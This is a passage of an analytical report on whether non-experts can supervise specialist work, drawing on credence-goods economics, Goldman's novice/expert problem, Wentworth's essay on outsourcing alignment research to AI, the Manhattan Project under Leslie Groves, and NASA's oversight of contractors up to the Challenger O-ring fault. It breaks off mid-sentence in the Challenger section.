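# Can non-experts supervise expert work? Evidence from past cases and what it means for overseeing AI research

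## What supervising a specialist involves

People often have authority over work they could not do themselves. Judges weigh the evidence of expert witnesses, regulators approve aircraft they could not build, and during the Second World War an army engineer directed the physicists who made the atomic bomb. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have studied parts of this arrangement. It has recently arisen again with research agents, AI systems that plan and run research steps, such as coding and experiments, with little human input.

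In this report, a specialist is a person or AI system that can do the work at a professional level. A non-specialist supervisor has authority over the work but could not do it unaided. That supervisor has four jobs: setting the goal, choosing people and approaches, checking the work, and deciding when to stop. These jobs require quite different amounts of specialist knowledge.

### The four jobs

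Setting the goal requires the least expertise of any part of supervision. The supervisor usually knows better than the specialist what the work is for, and can decide to send astronauts to the Moon without understanding rocketry. But the goal has to be possible, and a lay person may be unable to tell whether it is. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) opens with a comedy video called "The Expert", in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client has full authority over the goal but doesn't realize that it is impossible.

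Choosing people is harder. Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who argues that a company director without taste cannot recognise a good designer from a portfolio, and that prizes and past jobs mostly reflect fashion. Graham calls this the design paradox. Choosing between approaches is harder still, because the supervisor has to predict which will work, and the specialists themselves may disagree about that.

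How much a supervisor needs to know depends on the kind of check. An outcome check tests the result, such as whether the device works or the money exists. A process check examines the specialist's records, methods and reasoning. A lay person can often do an outcome check. Most of a process check requires expertise, though anyone can check whether a record exists or whether two dates agree. The supervisor can also bring in an independent expert, a specialist who neither works for nor depends on the one being checked, but then has to choose that expert too.

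Deciding when to stop depends partly on budgets and deadlines, which are the supervisor's responsibility. Stopping at success is easy if the outcome can be checked. Deciding when to give up is harder, because a year without results looks much the same to a lay person whether the approach is hopeless or a month away from working.

### When supervision is useful

Supervision is useful when it leads to a better result than the specialist would have produced alone. So a supervisor can be useful even if they are far worse at the work than the specialist.

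Take a specialist who is right 90% of the time, and a supervisor who rejects 60% of the wrong work and, by mistake, 20% of the right work. Out of 100 pieces:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Rejected | 18 | 6 | 24 |

Of every 100 results, the supervisor now accepts 76, of which 72 (about 94.7%) are correct. The supervisor rejects the other 24, although 18 of them, or three quarters, are also correct.

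More generally, let *p* be the share of the specialist's work that is right, *d* the share of wrong work that the supervisor rejects, and *f* the share of right work that the supervisor rejects. Accepted work is then right in a proportion

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

and this is higher than *p* whenever *d* is higher than *f*. So the supervisor only has to reject wrong work more readily than right work, which is a modest standard. Someone who rejected pieces by tossing a coin would leave the figure at 90%.

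Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose that each right piece adds 1 unit of value and each wrong piece that gets through subtracts *L*. Per 100 pieces, the specialist alone yields 90 − 10*L* and the supervised specialist yields 72 − 4*L*, so supervision is better only if an error does more than three times as much harm as a right piece does good. If the same supervisor checks a specialist who is right 99% of the time, accuracy rises only from 99% to about 99.5%. The supervisor discards 33 good pieces for each bad one, so an error has to do more than 33 times as much harm as a right piece does good for supervision to be worthwhile. A supervisor whose skill doesn't improve becomes less useful as the specialist improves, except where mistakes are very harmful.

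This assumes that rejected work is lost. If the specialist can try again with an independent 90% chance, the loss shrinks to needing about 1.3 attempts for each accepted piece. But attempts often aren't independent, because a specialist who misread the problem once will probably misread it again.

A real supervisor also rarely knows the 60% and 20% figures used in these calculations. To learn them, someone has to find out afterwards which of the accepted pieces were wrong, and with some kinds of work the buyer never finds out.

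### Work that the buyer cannot judge afterwards

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows more about it than the other. The harm depends on when the less informed side learns what the other knows. In 1970, Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate his classes with petrol, whose qualities everyone knows; clothes, which the buyer inspects before buying; and wine, which the buyer judges by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples.

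A specialist's customer does not know what he needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and the customer cannot tell that an adjustment would have been enough. The paper distinguishes undertreatment (the cheap repair when the car needed the expensive one), overtreatment (the expensive repair when the cheap one would have been enough) and overcharging (the cheap repair billed at the price of the expensive one).

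In their analysis, which of these a dishonest garage chooses depends on what the customer can check. If the customer pays only when the car runs afterwards, this outcome check rules out undertreatment. But if he cannot see what the mechanic did, the garage can overcharge by doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. It has no reason to overtreat, since that would cost it more and earn the same. If the customer can also ask for the replaced parts, a simple process check, overcharging no longer works. The garage then turns to overtreatment and replaces an engine that needed only adjusting. Each check prevents one kind of cheating but leaves another that takes more knowledge to detect. To detect overtreatment, the customer has to judge whether the old part was faulty, which requires most of a mechanic's expertise.

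Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that ordinary people were a third more likely than physicians and their relatives to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may differ from their patients in other ways, so overtreatment may not explain the whole gap. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

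The usual remedies mostly change the specialist's incentives without making the customer better informed. A warranty makes undertreatment costly for the specialist. Doctors who may not sell drugs don't profit from overprescribing them. Trade bodies also publish standard working times, which customers can compare with their bills. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers are honest only if customers can verify which treatment they received or a rule makes sellers liable for doing too little. Some further market conditions must also hold.

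A little knowledge can even leave customers worse off. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), a field experiment, found that customers who showed sellers their unreliable knowledge of what repair they needed paid more on average than those who did not. Online ratings, by contrast, helped customers find sellers who did adequate work at reasonable prices.

### Choosing between two experts

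The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the problem of choosing in its general form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own in the field that he would trust. Can he reasonably believe one over the other while remaining a novice? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that each expert gives, for their own view and against the rival's;
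2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people who judge experts, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

In the philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Levy goes through the same list and argues that using it well takes the expertise that the novice lacks.

Goldman grants that much of what an expert asserts is esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. When two experts argue, the novice can still notice that one answers every objection and the other answers none, and may infer that the first knows more. Levy thinks this evidence is nearly useless in the disputes people most want to settle, because a well-prepared industry advocate will usually out-argue a scientist who has never trained in debate.

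Agreement looks sturdier, but Goldman himself shows its limit with a piece of probability theory. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H. The weight of this as evidence is the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

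If Y is a disciple who agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right. This is the problem of correlated errors, in which several checkers share the same mistakes and adding more checkers does not remove them. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and objects to an assumption in the formal argument. Levy's practical worry is that scientists constantly and rightly depend on each other, and only someone inside a field can say when they do so too much.

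A novice who relies on appraisals and credentials must still decide whose appraisals to trust, and in long-running disputes both sides have people with excellent credentials. Experts' interests are easier to look into. Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. Levy replies that each side in a public controversy accuses the other of being bought, and that weighing one set of pressures against another requires inside knowledge.

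Goldman puts most hope in track records. A statement that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. If a forecaster keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that the forecaster must know something the novice doesn't, without having to learn it. Goldman also gives the example of landing a spacecraft on the Moon, which nobody could do by luck because there were indefinitely many procedures to choose from. Levy's counterexample is again the garage mechanic. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but it is poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

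Levy concludes that people use these criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its professors, and that the criteria can't help anyone who trusts the wrong institutions to begin with. This is a persuasive account of public controversies, but Levy is writing about disputes that persist, and he notes that a dispute tends not to last when the track record is plain to everyone. Many of the questions a supervisor has to settle may be of this easier kind. Unlike a newspaper reader, a supervisor can also order a test, demand the records, hire an independent expert or withhold payment. Levy also allows that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one.

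A supervisor can also be somewhere between a novice and a specialist. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to practise it. Goldman's weak sense of "expert" is close to this. It describes someone who knows the evidence and opinions in a field well but may be wrong on the main questions. Such a supervisor could follow a disagreement between two specialists and notice when one dodges a question. It is less clear whether they could catch a mistake that both specialists had made.

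### Is the client's ignorance the main obstacle?

Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), takes the pessimistic side. When people outsource thinking that they could not do themselves, he expects their own ignorance to be the main bottleneck. He is criticizing the plan to hand alignment research to an AI, and work in that field may be unusually hard to check. But he argues from human cases and states the claim generally.

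The client first has to find a real expert. Wentworth thinks someone who knows nothing of the field is at least as likely to hire a person who is equally clueless or happy to hide problems. An expert may then hand over work that looks right to the client and hide its faults. The two may also wrongly believe that they have understood each other. A well-meaning expert may ignore an incoherent request, do what seems sensible, and guess wrongly what the client wanted. Worst of all, clients often don't notice that they have failed, so they can't use the usual method of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

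Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model's inner workings reports that it is only predicting what text would typically follow such a question. The boss concludes that the model is not lying and that its answer is therefore reliable, although the answer was never evidence of whether the plan was good. The boss had an accurate report but did not know what it meant. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler.

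His remedy is for the client to learn the subject, and he thinks that partial knowledge helps in proportion to how much the client knows. The repair customers who paid more because they revealed partial knowledge are an awkward case for this view, though they were bargaining with sellers who could profit from that knowledge. He also offers no measurement showing that ignorance is the main bottleneck and not just a large one.

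The replies under the post do not deny that ignorant clients get into trouble. But one reviewer objects that Wentworth overlooks the main reason for hope, which is that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment could convince hardly anyone, just like someone with a wrong solution, and that the world does not look like that. The reviewer also sees a gap in this argument for hope. People could train an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible, but if they could not test its work in the field that matters, they would not know whether the training had carried over to that field.

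Another reader argues that a lay person can outsource a project if success is easy to recognise, the client can offer a reward large enough to attract capable people, and those people can do the work. On this view, President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the Moon, without understanding rocketry himself. Louis XV had money and honours to give for a smallpox vaccine, but there was no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. The reader suggests that large projects become manageable once someone breaks them into parts that a lay person can verify.

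The response in the thread was that a client who understands more can verify more. A client who instead hires someone to design the checks still needs a way to check the design, so is no better off, and the woman who wants seven perpendicular lines would do better to try drawing them herself. The reader agreed that alignment has no equivalent of looking at the drawing. The remaining dispute is over how much of a specialist's work ends in a result that an outsider can see has succeeded. The reader's examples of such results include the atomic bomb, but that kind of test comes only after someone has chosen the people, the approaches and when to stop.

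## An army engineer directs physicists: Leslie Groves and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Leslie Groves, an officer in the Army Corps of Engineers, took charge of it on 17 September 1942. He had never worked in nuclear physics, but many of the leading physicists of the day worked under him, and less than three years later the project exploded a test bomb in the New Mexico desert. Much of what people know about his methods comes from his own accounts, which are not always reliable.

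### What Groves knew

Groves knew construction. His biographer Robert S. Norris told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in 2013 that by the summer of 1942 Groves was involved in more than a hundred military building projects, including the Pentagon, and controlled about a million people.

Groves knew nothing about nuclear physics. In a June 1965 interview with the writer Stephane Groueff (*General Leslie Groves's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), he said he had known nothing about piles, as physicists then called nuclear reactors, until he took the job. He had expected to find the work almost ready for blueprints. Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer with a doctorate, briefed him first. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, added a little, and the scientists told him the rest.

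The gap in knowledge between Groves and the physicists was narrower than it sounds, because much of what Groves didn't know was unknown to everyone. In an earlier interview, in January 1965, he told Groueff that engineers designed the chemical plant for extracting plutonium on the basis of a millionth of a pound of it. Groves was also the specialist in factories and contractors, while hardly any of the physicists had ever dealt with industry, which made up most of the project.

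Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worked on chain reactions from the beginning, objected to this arrangement. Conant warned Groves that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project, already resented Bush and Conant for not being nuclear physicists, and would resent Groves more. Szilard's worry was reasonable, since many of the coming choices depended on physics. But this version of his view comes from Groves, who disliked him intensely. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, Szilard was complaining loudly in October 1942 that someone had to make decisions so that construction could begin, a complaint Groves shared.

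An army engineering background was not enough by itself to make someone a good supervisor of the physicists. Colonel James Marshall, the army engineer who directed the Army's part of the work before Groves, knew no nuclear physics either, and he delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. Groves supervised better in this case by doing what the scientists asked and moving to buy the site within two days.

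### "Within a factor of ten"

On 5 October 1942 Groves visited the University of Chicago, where Arthur Compton's laboratory was working out how to make plutonium in a nuclear reactor. He wanted to know how much plutonium or uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb) each bomb would need, because that would determine the size of the factories. About fifteen senior scientists derived the answer on a blackboard. Groves noticed that 10⁻⁶ had become 10⁻⁵ between two equations. He wondered whether they were testing him, and eventually asked about it. The speaker rubbed out the mistake, which had changed the result by a factor of ten. Groves had been in the job for less than three weeks and was well short of interactional expertise, but he could follow the arithmetic.

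He then asked how accurate the estimate was. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from his memoir, Groves recalled expecting an answer like 25 or 50 per cent. The scientists told him it was correct "within a factor of ten", so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

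To see why this is so bad for planning, suppose that engineers want three bombs a month and size the plant for 100 pounds per bomb. The plant makes 300 pounds a month, and the number of bombs depends on what a bomb really needs:

| Accuracy of the estimate | Material a bomb may need | Bombs per month |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25% | 75 to 125 lb | 4 to 2.4 |
| Within 50% | 50 to 150 lb | 6 to 2 |
| Within a factor of ten | 10 to 1,000 lb | 30 to 0.3 |

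An engineer can deal with the first two rows by building a somewhat larger plant. In the last row, a guarantee of three bombs a month requires a plant ten times as big, and if a bomb turns out to need only 10 pounds, that plant is a hundred times too big. (Groves told Groueff that the range was 0.3 to nine bombs a month, which doesn't fit a factor of ten.)

Groves didn't need expertise to ask the scientists how sure they were, but he couldn't check their answer, so he depended on them to admit how little they knew. They did, and their caution was justified. In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had indicated, a large revision but well within a factor of ten. Groves responded by doubling one of the uranium plants, although he suspected the estimate would come down again.

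The uncertainty had been known since at least November 1941, when a committee under Compton estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Bush forwarded the committee's findings to President Roosevelt. Groves, who was about to build the factories, learned of the problem eleven months later, and only because he asked.

### When to pay for several approaches

At the time of the same visit, the laboratory was studying four or five ways to cool a pile. By his own account, Groves cut these to two in a morning, with helium gas as the favourite. But he continued to pay for three ways of making bomb material. One was to produce plutonium in a pile. The other two separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, either by bending a beam of charged particles with magnets (the electromagnetic method) or by pumping a uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes (gaseous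 diffusion).

Groves gave Groueff a reason for treating the two choices differently. With cooling, the laboratory was spreading its effort over too many options and settling on none. With the bomb material, he and Conant feared a "scientific roadblock", a discovery that one of the methods was impossible no matter how much money or hard work went into it.

Suppose each of three methods has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A supervisor can get this improvement without knowing which method is best. But the improvement depends on independence, as does the value of agreement between experts. If bombs had turned out to need ten times more material than expected, all three methods would have struggled to produce enough.

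This policy came from the project's scientific leaders, who in May 1942 could not pick a front-runner among four methods and recommended pursuing all of them. Groves and Conant proposed dropping the fourth, the centrifuge, that November, after parts of a trial machine kept failing from vibration. Groves extended the idea to equipment. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, he had two chemical separation plants built where one would have been enough, at perhaps $50 million each, in case radioactive contamination made the first impossible to repair.

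Neither method of enriching uranium worked well enough alone. Magnet coils in the electromagnetic plant shorted out, and for a long time nobody could make a good barrier for gaseous diffusion. Groves decided to use the slightly enriched output of one process as the raw material for the other, which he could do only because he had kept both.

In April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about another method of enriching uranium, thermal diffusion, which the Navy was developing and which Bush and Conant had earlier judged too slow. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the project, and Groves had not kept up with its research. After the letter, Groves quickly had a plant built. Although he was already funding several approaches, he had missed a useful one and needed a specialist to point it out.

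### Deadlines

Groves gave the Chicago laboratory one week to decide on a pile design, but did not tell the scientists which to choose. According to the Department of Energy's history, he argued that even a wrong decision was better than none, and that the laboratory should pursue more than one design if none stood out, because time mattered more than money. Compton's compromise included a helium-cooled pile, but he also continued studies of liquid cooling, including Szilard's idea of using liquid metal, so Groves had eliminated less that morning than he later remembered.

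Groves's rule was to make any decision whose delay would hold up the project, "irrespective of how much data was available". Someone who understands construction can work out when a decision is due without understanding the physics behind it, but may not be able to judge whether the specialists can meet the date. In January 1943 Groves shocked the contractors for the electromagnetic plant by demanding that the first group of tanks be running by 1 July. He had to shut that group down in December because of faults, and the first four groups did not run together until April 1944, four months late. To save time, the project had skipped the pilot plant, which might have exposed some of these faults earlier.

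### Engineers to check the physicists

Groves chose the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium plants. He had worked with it on munitions plants, so he could judge its track record himself. Oppenheimer was a bolder choice, because he had no administrative experience or Nobel Prize, and colleagues doubted that he could run anything.

DuPont did not want the work. In the museum's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, also from 1965, Nichols recalled getting the company to sign up to design the chemical separation of plutonium. About two weeks later Thomas Chilton, a DuPont engineer, complained that Nichols had taken advantage of him, since there was no plutonium to work with. Chilton wanted a committee to determine whether the whole project was feasible. Groves appointed one in November 1942, with Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three DuPont men.

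The committee toured the laboratories for two weeks. It put gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant, although Ernest Lawrence, who led the electromagnetic work, argued passionately for that method. Conant disagreed with the committee because a diffusion plant would produce no enriched uranium until it was complete, and the two sides compromised. Nichols considered the appraisal the best any committee had done, but it was not obviously correct. By the end of summer 1943, Groves had doubled the electromagnetic plant and limited the diffusion plant to supplying it with partly enriched uranium. Experienced engineers could judge a factory better than the physicists could, but nobody yet knew how to make the barrier that gaseous diffusion required.

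DuPont came close to being an independent expert. It did not work for the physicists, and it eventually agreed to a fee of one dollar above its costs and gave the government its patents, so it had little reason to exaggerate the project's prospects. It told Groves that mass production of plutonium was possible by 1945 at best, and that it thought the chances low. But Groves had asked for the appraisal and put DuPont staff on the committee partly to recruit the company. He also went ahead before every doubt was resolved. He told DuPont to begin design and construction on 1 December 1942, the day before the physicist Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

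Groves's circle also tried to keep experts to the questions they could answer. Nichols remembered three days of meetings at which British physicists argued that the diffusion plant was impossible. Conant finally took aside their senior scientist, James Chadwick, and told him that he should not be judging what an American compressor manufacturer could do. The Americans wanted his opinion on the theory.

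Sometimes the dispute was really about the goal. When the Chicago scientists wanted every reactor at Hanford to be different, DuPont asked Nichols whether he wanted plutonium or to "advance the art". Nichols wanted plutonium, so DuPont built identical reactors.

### Helium and the plutonium gun

Groves's choice of helium lasted less than five months. He told Groueff that DuPont had investigated it thoroughly and gone back to water. The official history gives the physicists more credit. DuPont at first agreed with Groves, ranking helium first of four coolants and water last. Then Fermi's calculations showed that a pile would have more neutrons to spare than anyone had expected, which made a water-cooled design from Chicago feasible. Crawford Greenewalt, who led DuPont's technical group, also feared that the helium compressors would be late and that the pile's shell would leak. He reluctantly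 adopted the Chicago design in February 1943. The mistake did little harm because Groves's deadline had not stopped the work on liquid cooling.

The plutonium gun was a more serious failure. The gun, the simplest bomb design, fires one piece of nuclear material into another. This works with uranium-235, but plutonium from a pile contains an isotope whose atoms sometimes split spontaneously. That can start the chain reaction before the pieces have come fully together, so most of the explosive force is lost. Los Alamos began receiving plutonium from the pilot pile in Tennessee only in spring 1944, and it changed the bomb's design as a result of its studies that summer.

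The alternative was implosion, in which ordinary explosives drive the plutonium together from outside. The scientist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on it very enthusiastically for some time. Having a second design ready mattered as much here as it had with the uranium plants, but this time it seems to have depended mostly on one specialist's persistence.

### Who wanted the extra tubes at Hanford?

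The first full-sized reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944. According to the Department of Energy's *B Reactor*, it had 2,004 aluminium tubes to hold uranium and a design power of 250,000 kilowatts. The original Chicago design had 1,500 tubes. Within hours of starting, the reactor began to shut itself down.

The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that captures neutrons very readily. Physicists measure this tendency in barns. In the museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled that the highest value then known was about 50,000 barns, while xenon-135's was about 3.5 million. Operators overcame the effect by loading uranium into the spare tubes. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) reports that the reactor settled at a steady power with around 1,950 tubes in use, leaving only about 50 spare.

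Nichols told the popular version of how the extra tubes were added. In his account, DuPont's engineers heard that 1,500 was the right number and replied that they would need at least 2,000, because they never built anything without a factor of safety. The scientists took this as an insult to their intelligence, and the Army sided with DuPont. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* also describes some scientists complaining that DuPont was too cautious, and Norris credits both Groves and DuPont for the extra tubes.

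Accounts from others who were involved differ. George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, warned in the museum's *George Graves's Interview* that part of the tale was legend. As he remembered it, the Chicago scientists themselves asked for extra tubes while DuPont was trying to refuse further design changes. DuPont gave in but insisted on keeping a 10% reserve in the reactor's capacity to sustain a reaction. Babcock recalled that he and Graves had told DuPont's management that the 1,500-tube reactor would probably not reach its design power. Bankoff instead credits another DuPont man, Hood Worthington, with ordering a one-third margin as normal engineering practice.

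The figure of 1,500 may have reflected a limit on uranium rather than the physicists' confidence. Weinberg (2004), in a reply also titled *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, explains that Compton had told him and Eugene Wigner, the reactor's chief designer, to manage with 200 tons of uranium because it was scarce. By the time DuPont arrived, much more was available. Weinberg had heard second-hand that Fermi was the first to suggest a larger reactor and that Graves made the decision. John Wheeler, a physicist in DuPont's group, had long worried that fission products might absorb too many neutrons. According to the museum's profile of Graves, he added the tubes at Wheeler's urging, while Wheeler recalled that Graves's constant questions had prompted him to think of such problems.

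None of these people names a physicist who opposed the margin. Most likely, DuPont's engineers decided on it, Wheeler and perhaps Fermi encouraged them, and some scientists in Chicago complained. Groves and Nichols at most settled the argument. But that was worth doing, and even without knowing about xenon, they could see that a reactor unlike any built before should have room for error. It also helped that DuPont's engineers had different habits from the physicists and could question Wheeler freely.

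### Secrecy, memory and luck

Most people on the project did not have that freedom. Under a policy called compartmentalization, Groves's organisation told them only what they needed for their jobs. Drivers carrying plutonium from Hanford handed it over in Utah to drivers from Los Alamos, so that neither group knew both ends of the journey.

Nichols said that limiting what scientists could see of each other's work protected security and also saved time, because good scientists otherwise spend about half their time keeping up with their field. He admitted there were complaints that people made mistakes because they lacked information. He answered that he, Conant and Groves travelled between sites, noticed when one group's work was inconsistent with another's, and brought the right people together. This left three men, none of them a nuclear physicist, to spot technical conflicts that the physicists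 might have found themselves. A supervisor who cannot judge the work depends on scientists to criticize each other's work, which requires them to see it.

Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves considered the scientists' work only one of many crucial parts of the project. On that view, restricting what they knew looks like ordinary management. It is hard to tell how much the restrictions hurt the project, because nobody ran it without them.

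Groves did not always know what was going on either. Compton started building Fermi's pile under a university grandstand in Chicago without telling him. When Groves found out, he and a group of scientists including Lawrence and Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment posed little danger to the city.

Groves's recollections also vary. In his memoir the factor of ten "horrified" him, but when Groueff asked whether it had shocked him, he replied, "I don't shock." In January 1965 he said he had struck out the cooling methods himself, but in June he said everyone had agreed to drop them. The factor-of-ten story is still believable because it fits the wide range in Compton's 1941 report. His account of cutting the cooling options is less believable, because the laboratory kept studying liquid cooling.

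The case is also subject to survivorship bias. People study Groves's methods because the bomb worked, but one success is weak evidence of how often such methods succeed. DuPont's managers, who knew the plutonium plan well, had thought it would probably not deliver in 1945. If xenon-135 had captured slightly more neutrons, the spare tubes might not have been enough, and Groves's haste would now look reckless.

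Groves also had a check that required no expertise, which was whether the test bomb exploded on 16 July 1945. No physicist could have persuaded him that a failed bomb had worked. He had smaller checks of this kind earlier, when Fermi's pile sustained a reaction and when the Hanford reactor could not hold its power. But the decisive test came after the project had spent nearly all its money, and it covered only the plutonium bomb. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used a material that no one had tried in a nuclear explosion. Groves wrote that they could not be sure uranium would behave like plutonium, although they knew of no reason why it should be greatly different.

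## NASA and its contractors, from Saturn to Columbia

Groves checked his physicists by bringing in engineers from another organisation. NASA relied more on employing people who could do the contractors' work themselves. During Apollo, the programme that put astronauts on the Moon in 1969, more than 500 contractors did most of the work, while NASA's engineers planned it, awarded the contracts and oversaw the results. *The Program Management Concept*, a history of how NASA ran Apollo, suggests that NASA's engineers had to be about as competent as the contractors to oversee them.

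If that is right, a non-specialist supervisor starts at a serious disadvantage. But technical competence alone wasn't enough. The NASA centre best known for this approach also managed the boosters whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and some of its engineers had identified the fault years earlier.

### Dirty hands

The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, developed the Saturn rockets for Apollo. Its first director, Wernher von Braun, had led rocket work for the German army and then the US Army, and his team was used to building rockets itself. According to *The Center in the Saturn Years*, a chapter of a history of Marshall, the team built the first 17 Redstone missiles and then trained Chrysler's staff to make them. The later Saturns were too big a job for Marshall alone. *Managing Saturn* nevertheless quotes von Braun's rule that technical staff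 must "keep their hands dirty" by working on in-house projects to keep their knowledge up to date.

Marshall engineers who had built a prototype knew what it should cost. Karl Heimburg, who ran the test laboratory, recalled companies asking three times the proper price and Marshall replying that it would make the item itself.

Marshall also stationed staff in the contractors' plants to watch the work, at times as much as a tenth of its workforce. Its engineers called this practice "penetration", and it was nearly the opposite of delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's own employees approve its work. The Air Force had assigned 8 officials to the contract for the Centaur rocket, and Marshall assigned 140 when it took over. Contractors also had to bring hardware to Huntsville for testing, even if they had already tested it themselves. Marshall preferred to test full-size equipment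 in exaggerated conditions, sometimes until it wore out.

Von Braun kept track of all this through one-page weekly notes from his laboratory chiefs and project managers, which he returned with comments in the margins. In 1967 he saw a pressure reading from an engine test in one of these notes, remembered that it might allow a lower pressure in a fuel tank, and asked what the people working on that rocket stage were doing. He also rewarded people who reported bad news. When a young engineer admitted that his last-minute adjustment had sent a Redstone rocket out of control, von Braun brought him a bottle of champagne.

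Tests made up about half the cost of the Saturn project in labour and materials. At one point Marshall's engineers were taking apart every second stage that North American Aviation delivered, which almost stopped production and endangered President Kennedy's deadline. James Webb, the head of NASA, told von Braun to stop, saying, "We've got to trust American industry." At the meeting that followed, an engineer held up a rag as an example of what they were finding inside the hardware. The compromise was to spend 10% of NASA's funding on in-house expertise, which included checking contractors.

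Anyone can understand a rag in a rocket. The specialists had done a process check that Webb could not have done, but it produced evidence that he could judge. (One rag doesn't show that it was worth dismantling every stage, of course.)

Marshall's engineers trusted reliability statistics less, because NASA built too few rockets for random testing. According to Marshall lore, headquarters once asked von Braun how reliable a Saturn stage was. He asked five laboratory directors whether the stage would cause trouble, each answered "Nein", and he reported a reliability of 0.99999, or one failure in 100,000. NASA's management later gave the same figure for the shuttle and apparently meant it seriously.

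### The in-house engineers find a fault

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The Utah company Morton Thiokol made them under a contract that Marshall managed. Thiokol shipped them by rail in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. Thiokol expected the pressure inside the motor to squeeze the joint tighter, but in a 1977 test the metal bent the other way and the joint opened. Feynman (1987), a physicist who helped investigate the accident, explained in a lecture that the rubber therefore had to expand into a widening gap within fractions of a second, which made its springiness essential.

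*The Challenger Accident*, a later chapter of the Marshall history, reports that two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and his boss John Miller, wanted a new joint. In January 1978 they warned that leaks could cause "catastrophic failure", and a year later they called the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol replied that the seals had leaked only after many cycles of pressure and release, and that careful assembly would prevent leaks in flight. Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because complete motors had not leaked in repeated ground firings.

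NASA was also testing less than it had for Saturn. Large solid rockets were expensive to test, and to save money Marshall had moved away from testing parts separately. George Hardy, who managed the boosters for Marshall at the time, later thought the tests had been too few and too mild. In 1980 a review committee asked for a test programme that included firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, but NASA did not carry it out before the first shuttle flight.

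Ray and Miller did the job Marshall kept in-house engineers to do. They were independent of Thiokol, understood the test and disagreed with Thiokol's reading of it. But their managers then had to choose between two groups of specialists. This resembles Goldman's problem of the novice and the two experts, except that these managers were engineers.

### How a fault became normal

Some O-rings came back from shuttle flights eroded, or with soot behind them where hot gas had blown past. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA classed the rings from December 1982 as a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after more serious damage, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who by then managed the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found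 that the officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

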